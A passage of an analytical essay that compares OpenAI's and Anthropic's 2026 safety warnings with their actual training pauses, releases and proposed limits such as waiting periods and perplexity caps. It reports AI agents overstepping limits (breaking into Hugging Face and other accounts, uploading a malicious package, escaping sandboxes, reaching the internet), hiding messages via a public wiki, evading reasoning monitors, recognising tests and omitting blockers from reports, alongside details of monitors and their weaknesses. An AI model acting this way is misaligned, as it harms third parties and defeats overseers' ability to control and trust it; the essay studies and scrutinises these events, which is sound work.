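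The longer delay was to OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which restarted on August 28. OpenAI has not published when this delay began. If it began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it lasted 39 days. Counted only from the announcement, it lasted ten days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay mostly affected successors to the model OpenAI was about to release.

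OpenAI's finding that Astra might be Critical cannot have started the two-week pause. OpenAI reached that conclusion on the night of August 6, when the pause had been under way for days or had already ended. The finding had the narrower effect of leading OpenAI to stop Astra work that did not meet its new controls and begin monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development once it reached Critical. OpenAI let Astra work continue where it met the new controls. It could defend this by pointing out that it had so far said only that Astra "may" be Critical, a qualification that Forlini's article omitted. Company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September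 OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The incident therefore explains the two-week pause better than the framework does.

Forlini also called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. That is true only if "development" excludes internal deployment, because OpenAI had already paused the internal deployment of a model in July to build new safeguards, a decision Mowshowitz praised.

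The slowdown did cost OpenAI money. The company estimated that the new monitoring needed computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models used. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The monitoring is more persuasive evidence that the warnings limit what OpenAI does, because the company has to keep paying for it as long as the rule lasts, whereas a two-week pause ends by itself.

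### Clearing Astra for release

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same post, it said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical without also having cleared it for release. Any delay the framework caused must have come in the preceding 25 days, when OpenAI was calling Astra only possibly Critical.

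OpenAI supported its decision with test results. In one set of tests, people's tricks for getting around a model's refusals (jailbreaks) were used as the measure:

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In another test, based on the July attack, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the original test and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also did not try to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions.

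These are large improvements on the behavior that caused the trouble. But OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, and did not say in advance what score would be good enough. The tests also covered only how Astra behaves, and the decision to restart the largest run depended just as much on whether a badly behaved model could escape its training environment. On escape, OpenAI provided only a description of its controls and its assurance that they were in place.

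OpenAI's evidence on monitoring had a different weakness. On August 26 it reported that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that kind of behavior. Monitors improved this way should do well on the original incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would do on a new one.

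OpenAI did not change its definition of Critical to suit its decision on Astra. The definition it applied on September 1 is the same as the one it had published on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework while it was still deciding about Astra, which would have given it a chance to move the threshold so that Astra would not meet it. OpenAI's room for judgment was instead in how it interpreted the word "sufficiently".

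OpenAI also cleared Astra before it knew the full extent of what its agents had done. In late July it knew of a small number of break-ins to accounts on other services. Kahn reported that it later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes another case, in which agents used a public wiki to exchange messages. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. These discoveries do not show that the August controls failed, because until the September 20 incident, all the activity OpenAI had reported dated from July 20 or earlier.

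### The second pause

On September 20, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The direct harm seems to have been slight, but this was the first publicly known real test of the August controls.

The controls detected the problem quickly but did not stop the run promptly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, half of OpenAI's target time. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff who received one of the most serious alerts had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes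 that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that class, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25 without saying when it had started. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", so the pause had begun before the announcement. Training resumed on October 1, after a pause of 6 to 11 days. Altman and Brockman cited this pause in November as a step OpenAI had already taken. The record supports them, although they could have mentioned how short it was.

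This time OpenAI had stated more clearly that it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break through its own defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models try to escape. The models broke out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had tried to separate. The company fixed these flaws before it restarted training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

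Outsiders can check one part of this account. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have since released a corrected version and a public record of the flaw. That makes it hard to dismiss the testing as a formality, but it is weaker evidence that the agents found every way out.

The day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

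The delay in reporting also meant that, for 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public announcements would have believed its most advanced training was still paused.

### Who decided

OpenAI made every decision in the table by itself. On August 18, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Because OpenAI acted alone, no outsider had to agree before it restarted.

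It is harder to say who inside the company decided. In July OpenAI reported that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It planned to take the completed review to that committee and to its Safety Advisory Group. But briefing a committee does not give it the final say, and *Path to Astra* uses "we" for both the restart on August 28 and the decision that Astra was safe enough to release. In its August 26 post, two days before the restart of its largest run was approved, OpenAI promised clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

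### GPT-6.2 Astra in November

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next version of Astra did about as well as the first on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool greatly reduced these omissions.

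Two other findings, which OpenAI reported in system card passages that Mowshowitz quoted, are more worrying. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had relied largely on behavioral tests and monitoring to clear the first Astra. Monitoring is less useful if the model can evade it, as is a perfect score in a test with bait if the model recognizes the bait.

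On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a plan that still combined alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra without saying how unreliable monitoring would have to become before Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling applied.

### Did the safeguards set the date, or did the date set the safeguards?

OpenAI's framework may have delayed Astra until the safeguards were ready, or OpenAI may have declared the safeguards ready when it wanted to release the model. The second explanation could be true without anyone having lied, because people working toward a launch date can sincerely come to believe that the latest test results are good enough.

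The first reading fits the training record fairly well. OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do, took on ongoing monitoring and, in September, abandoned a model it had already used computing power to train. But much of this followed from two security incidents rather than from the framework. The evidence for a delayed release is much weaker. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but it did not say when it had originally planned to release the model.

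An internal launch schedule from before August 7 would be the best evidence of whether concerns about safeguards delayed Astra. If OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-August, the concerns probably delayed it by a few weeks. If the plan was always early September, they may not have delayed it at all. Test records would also help, especially if they showed that OpenAI wrote down the required scores beforehand and that Astra failed some tests, went back for more work and then passed. If OpenAI chose the required scores after seeing the results, that would suggest the concerns did not limit the release.

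The September 20 incident cannot settle the matter alone, since careful engineers also miss security holes. The answer depends on what OpenAI's staff knew on August 28. If somebody had reported the gap in the network controls and managers restarted the run anyway, the second reading would be hard to reject. If nobody had noticed the gap, we would need to know how hard they had looked. OpenAI reported attacking its own defenses during the first pause too, so it would help to compare its effort in August with its effort in late September.

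METR has asked for investigations that could answer some of this. It wants independent researchers to trace misbehavior to its causes in training and judge whether a company's planned fixes would reliably address them, The Decoder reported. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI cleared Astra 25 days after its first warning about the model.

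## Checking Anthropic's words against its training and releases

Amodei has warned about the speed of AI more often than the head of any other frontier lab, so Anthropic's decisions deserve the same check as OpenAI's. They are harder to check because Anthropic's most publicized restraint concerns a training run that has not begun, whereas OpenAI stopped and restarted training that was already running.

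| Date in 2026 | Warning, promise or disclosure | Training or release decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops an earlier promise to pause if safety lags behind | Staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24 |
| April 7 | Anthropic publishes the Mythos Preview system card | It gives the model to a small number of partners only |
| June 4 to 10 | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause AI, and Amodei writes that AI is moving at a "lightning pace" | It releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on June 9 |
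| By September 1 | Anthropic discloses that Claude took unauthorized actions in security tests | It pauses some training |
| September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing on September 12 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | Amodei publishes his second essay on November 30 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and puts off pretraining its next model |

The gap between major releases shrank from about three months to about two after Amodei wrote in a September essay that companies had to slow down. This is weak evidence against him, because a model released in November was probably already in training when he published it. The releases of early 2027 will be a fairer test.

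The week in June is more awkward for Anthropic. On June 4, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and promised to help build the systems for doing so. Five days later it released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web. The day after that, Amodei complained that AI was advancing much faster than policy. Anthropic broke no promise, since the option it had asked for did not exist yet, but it was responsible for some of the speed Amodei described.

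### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic had withheld a finished model once before. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, starting a race that Anthropic's wait had not prevented. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. Anyone can confirm these dates, but how much Anthropic lost by waiting is a guess, because nobody can know whether Claude would have attracted as many users as ChatGPT if it had come first.

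The wait was much shorter with Mythos Preview. Partners received the model on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity work, giving them a chance to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similarly powerful tool. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. Its safeguards largely kept the public from using the hacking abilities that had worried Anthropic, but most of the model's other abilities went on sale.

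This decision probably cost Anthropic money, because for nine weeks it couldn't sell its best model to most of its customers. How much it cost depends partly on whether the company had enough computing power in April to serve such a model to everyone, which outsiders can't see. If it didn't, some of the delay would have happened even without concerns about hacking. The decision was also easy to reverse, since no rule required it.

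### Claude's own incidents

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reported that in one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library from which Python programmers download code. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. In one case, a third party's test environment was also misconfigured.

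Anthropic relied on that last fact when it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of bad aims. It later backed away from the letter, which made sense because a faulty test environment can explain how Claude reached real systems but not everything it did there. The misconfiguration explains most of the harm if Claude had good reason to think the systems were part of an exercise. But if Claude saw signs that they were real and carried on, Anthropic also had an alignment problem.

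Anthropic's response went further than the letter. It paused some training, gave pretraining researchers security work, and moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, Axios reported. Anthropic also built a system that monitors a model's actions during a test and ends the task if the model appears to be trying to escape, and it blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

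The exit criteria are the most interesting part because they tied the end of the restriction to finished work instead of a date. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them. The stop on new features also had a visible commercial cost, although it slowed product development more than model development. At least one item on the list was not a reaction to the summer's events, since Fortune reported that the transfer of engineers began in April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

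### The announcements of November 30

Amodei's second essay listed several measures at once. Some were complete, and others had barely started.

| Measure | Status in early December | What would end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems | Finished | Nothing left to end |
| Moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work | Finished | No end date |
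| Moving more than 100 others | Under way | No end date |
| Putting off pretraining of the next model | Under way until January | Anthropic can extend it if its progress is too slow |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | Under way | Better misuse classifiers |
| Delaying full internal deployment of one frontier model | Announced without an end date | Anthropic's judgment after more testing |
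| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | An experiment | Anthropic can lengthen, shorten or drop it |

Anthropic can reverse any of the unfinished measures without anyone's permission. It can also undo the staff moves, though that would take longer and its employees would notice.

The security repairs are the least informative item. A count of 18,000 could include thousands of trivial faults, and outsiders don't know how many serious ones remain. Some reports also attributed the repairs to the pretraining delay, but the delay had lasted a few weeks at most when Amodei published the number, so much of the work may have been done before it began.

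It is unclear when the pause on general release began. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the pause had delayed some launches. Yet Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November. Either the pause began after that launch and was only weeks old when Amodei announced it, or Anthropic made an exception. Both are compatible with what he wrote, but a reader who pictured a long period without launches would be wrong.

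Delaying a model's full internal deployment could slow research directly, because researchers would have to work without it. But some of them may have had the model throughout the delay, since only "full" deployment was delayed.

### Moving pretraining from November to January

Amodei explained the pretraining delay in four sentences, which StanislavKrym reprinted. Anthropic had recently decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei added that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

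He did not give the original start date or the new one. His wording fits a run that was delayed six weeks, from November 20 to January 1, as well as one that was delayed 13 weeks, from November 1 to January 31.

He was also vague about what will end the delay. Anthropic will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", in the words Johnson quoted. Without a published test, that depends on how Anthropic's leaders feel in January. The delay does well on only one of the five questions for telling a limit from a worry, the one about consequences, because Anthropic specified which activity stops.

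Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, six weeks would be half its lead. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, since Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and can make up part of the time. Lifland noted that research had not stopped and estimated that the delay would shift the arrival of dangerous abilities by days.

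The hardest thing to establish is whether Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Its December charts include an unreleased model from November, which gives some support to the LessWrong commenter's suspicion that the company was just between two runs. A company with a strong new model has plenty to do before it needs another. But labs can prepare one large run while they finish the last, so the November model doesn't show that Anthropic would have waited anyway.

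One commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and another that Anthropic would be sacrificing trust for a very small gain. Those are good reasons to doubt that Amodei invented the delay. They are less useful against the possibility that the run was going to slip by two or three weeks anyway, and Anthropic extended the delay to six weeks and presented all of it as a deliberate pause. Employees might not consider that a scandal. A training schedule or chip reservation from before the decision would settle the question, and an embedded evaluator could ask to see either one.

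Until then, Anthropic's staff moves are better evidence than the timing of its training runs. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of people to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models efficiently). The next 100 or more include several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. The 150 engineers who began moving in April had built products, so their absence mostly slowed features, whereas the people moving now make models more capable. If Anthropic were merely between two training runs, it would want them preparing for the next one.

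Anthropic has not published what share of its researchers moved. If most of them are still in their new jobs after pretraining starts, the moves will have lasted longer than the publicized delay. If they return in January, Anthropic will have reassigned a pretraining team temporarily, while it had less pretraining to do.

### Waiting 14 days

Amodei's other restraint applies once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier. The company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Häggström quoted the rule in full, alongside the longer one that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

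| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposal for law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Any that advances the frontier | Those with significantly greater capabilities |
| Forbidden use | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities | Any use that enhances future frontier models' capabilities |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency |
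| Companies covered | One | All frontier companies |

Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. Its rule is wider than his proposal in that it covers any advance, not only a significant one, but its ban is narrower because it depends on the research's aim. A team could use the new model to repair the software that runs training and argue that the aim was reliability. Under the wording Amodei proposed for the law, that team would have to consider whether its repairs also made the next model better.

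The early history of Mythos Preview shows how much the length of the waiting period could matter. If its training had ended on February 24, the day staff got an early version, a 14-day rule would have let Anthropic use it for capabilities research from March 10, still four weeks before partners received it. A 60-day rule would have delayed that use until April 25. Outside partners would then have had the model for more than two weeks before Anthropic's own researchers could use it to build its successor, reversing the usual advantage of internal deployment.

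The example assumes that the 14-day period started on February 24, but the starting point is a weakness in the rule. Labs use early versions of a model while training continues. If the period starts only when training ends, and nothing restricts the model before then, researchers could use a nearly finished version for weeks, stop for 14 days, and resume. Anthropic could close this gap by starting the period when an employee first uses the model and banning capabilities research until the period ends.

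Amodei defended the short period by saying that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors to keep launching models. Häggström objected on moral grounds and called the offer "lame". He thinks a company that might be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position makes more sense if the purpose is to learn how to run such a rule, because a short trial can show which uses are hard to classify and how staff get around the ban. But Anthropic would have to publish what it learns, and a 60-day trial would teach it more.

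The rule responds to a real acceleration in AI research. A few weeks before the essay, Anthropic said that its models had reached its own threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, which Mythos Preview had fallen short of in April. Earlier in November, METR had found that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic's researchers now gain a great deal from each new model, so the company's first waiting period, even at 14 days, holds back their work more than it would have a year earlier. But the next pretraining run will start in January at the earliest, so the rule may not be seriously tested for months unless Anthropic applies it to improved versions of models it already has.

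### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei wrote in November that at many points Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He linked the sentence to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had published nine reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both men's lists.

Some of Amodei's examples involve Anthropic turning down business. Anthropic doesn't serve companies based in China, and its models block biology requests so aggressively that they also block some legitimate work. He said the company had seen worrying results when it tested how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for that purpose. Customers can confirm that these restrictions exist, but only Anthropic knows how much revenue it has lost to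 them.

The dispute with the Pentagon is better documented. Claude was the first frontier model authorized for the US government's classified networks, according to Fudan University, but Anthropic barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded more, Anthropic refused, at the risk of losing a very large customer. The refusal also brought new customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the following days, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic could hardly have counted on these customers beforehand, so refusing was still a sacrifice, but they make the final financial cost unclear.

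Other examples are political. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its support for limits on exporting advanced chips to China is a weaker example of sacrifice, since the limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei also cited the company's long safety reports and its contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

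Most of these choices lost Anthropic money or goodwill but did not slow its research. The delay of Mythos Preview comes closest to an exception, but it limited the release while staff kept using the model. Even if every item on Amodei's list is accurate, Anthropic could still have been advancing AI as fast as it could.

Calvin's list is largely about that speed. His first four items were a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy use of computing to accelerate AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, because the company did these things before he made the call. It works less well as a defense of the company's whole record, which he was praising. The deals also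 give Anthropic a strong reason to keep using that much computing power.

Two more items concerned changes to Anthropic's safety framework, which Amodei defended as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better: the letter to Congress about Claude's incidents, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal AI bill that leaked in October. Amodei retreated from the second-place comment in a footnote to his November essay, writing that a race to the top still works to some extent when the company setting the example is not the leader. If he is right, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has so far and still keep some of its influence.

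The draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that it put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. It left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei's November essay took nearly the opposite position on state law. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may never have reflected his view. The next text Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

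Mowshowitz accepted that several of Amodei's examples had cost Anthropic a lot, and he did not think any of them was a scheme. But he thought legitimate outside pressures had forced the company's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If Anthropic had no practical alternative, even an expensive choice can be poor evidence of what its leaders would do when they had one.

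Anthropic's claim about revenue is easier to believe than its claim about the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit two quarters in a row and had told investors to expect a $30 trillion market. Fable 5 still beat every other public model on the major benchmarks when it went on sale, nine weeks after Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, though Anthropic might have been further ahead without its sacrifices.

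## Measuring how much a promised delay slows progress

Anthropic has promised to delay one pretraining run by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is shorter, but if Anthropic keeps to it, it will probably slow the company more because it applies to every new model. To compare promises like these, a reader has to estimate how much later a specific AI ability will arrive under each one.

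### A first estimate by arithmetic

Suppose a lab takes 90 days to develop each generation of models and must then wait 14 days before starting work on the next. Each generation now takes 104 days, so the lab makes 90/104 of the progress it would otherwise have made in a year, a cut of about 13 percent. In general, a wait of *w* days cuts the rate of progress by *w*/(*g* + *w*), where *g* is the number of days a generation takes without the wait.

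A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If AI tools let the lab build a generation in 30 days, a 14-day wait cuts the rate by 32 percent. However fast the research becomes, a lab that has to wait 60 days each time can't produce more than about six generations a year, which is why Amodei can call a waiting period a speed limit.

A one-time delay doesn't change the rate of progress. If a lab stopped all its research for 42 days, everything afterwards would arrive 42 days late. A 14-day wait with each generation would add up to the same delay after three generations and would keep increasing it.

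These figures are too high, because no lab stops work during a wait. Its researchers can still use the previous model to clean data and test new training methods. If they work 80 percent as fast with the old model as they would with the new one, they lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work in a 14-day wait.

| Waiting period | Cut in the rate of progress if all work stops | Cut if work continues at 80 percent of full speed |
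|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13 percent | 3 percent |
| 60 days | 40 percent | 12 percent |
| 90 days | 50 percent | 17 percent |

The 80 percent is an invented figure, and the answer depends heavily on it. The real figure can't be taken from Anthropic's poll of its researchers, because the poll compared Mythos Preview with having no AI. A lab could measure it by giving some teams the old model and similar teams the new one for a few weeks, then comparing their results.

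### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project has tried to do this more carefully by simulating how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland reported results for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at AI research, so that AI companies could fully automate that research. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

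| Restraint | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to a top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its simulation slightly underestimates the effect. By that estimate, Anthropic loses about one day of progress for every two or three weeks of delay. The loss is small because researchers can spend the six weeks improving their training methods, which the delayed run can then use.

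These numbers are all medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stressed that they are highly uncertain. They also rest on assumptions that increase the estimated slowdown. For the longer wait, the group assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Congress is very unlikely to act that fast, and Amodei proposed covering only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

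I would not put much weight on the difference between, say, two weeks and three. The ranking is more believable because, as in the simple arithmetic, a repeated restraint has more effect than a single one. It is also the opposite of the ranking in the headlines, most of which were about the six weeks.

Lifland and his colleagues favor a pause and a much longer slowdown than any of these measures would produce. Even if China's government turned out to be determined to race, they would resume research no faster than they needed to avoid losing. People with these views might be inclined to find a company's delay trivial, but Lifland called Anthropic's 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it good practice for longer ones.

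Amodei wrote in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. But the group estimates that the waiting period he wants Congress to require would add five months at most.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A delay ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then. A limit on capability would last until the lab met some condition, but it needs a measure of capability that several companies can accept. Pachocki proposed perplexity as the measure, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

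Suppose a model reads a new sentence and gives three correct words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how to turn such probabilities into a score. Each word's surprisal is the negative of the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so the three surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, 2 bits, is the model's loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, or 4, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2.

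OpenAI published its models' loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as AI researchers usually do, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model. These drops look tiny compared with the changes in what the models could do.

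*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He didn't know what they would be, and admitted that OpenAI might not be testing for them. The best reason to use perplexity is that a limit on it could stop a lab before it reached abilities nobody had predicted, while a test of hacking or biology can only catch an ability that somebody thought of beforehand.

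Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on the computing power used in training, because labs keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same amount of computing. That is how most Claude models of 2026 stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

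### Seven times faster, by one measure

Outsiders could also use OpenAI's figures to estimate how fast its pretraining was improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, which covered 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

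A lab would need less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, compared with two years and nine months at the old one. A limit at 0.70 would not slow the lab until it got there, so where the first limit lies matters as much as whether one exists. At the new rate, a six-week delay could lose the lab as much pretraining progress as it would have made in about ten months at the old rate, but only if it also stopped improving its methods.

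Extending the new line very far is risky. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, suggests that the steep line could reflect delayed gains arriving together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart is consistent with this. He saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted it, but OpenAI conceded that its sample of text was small.

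Loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster. Two broader indexes of capability don't show the same break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. To explain the difference, METR's researchers hypothesized that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

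### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious faults as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives the scores of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for Pachocki because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic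 の研究* (2026).

Kaplan also argued that a lab could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, gave the extreme example of a model that never produced the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, because it would give the correct letter a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have trouble with a subtler one, or with a company that had an honest reason to change its training method.

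His third objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlighted a related concern from Anthropic that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

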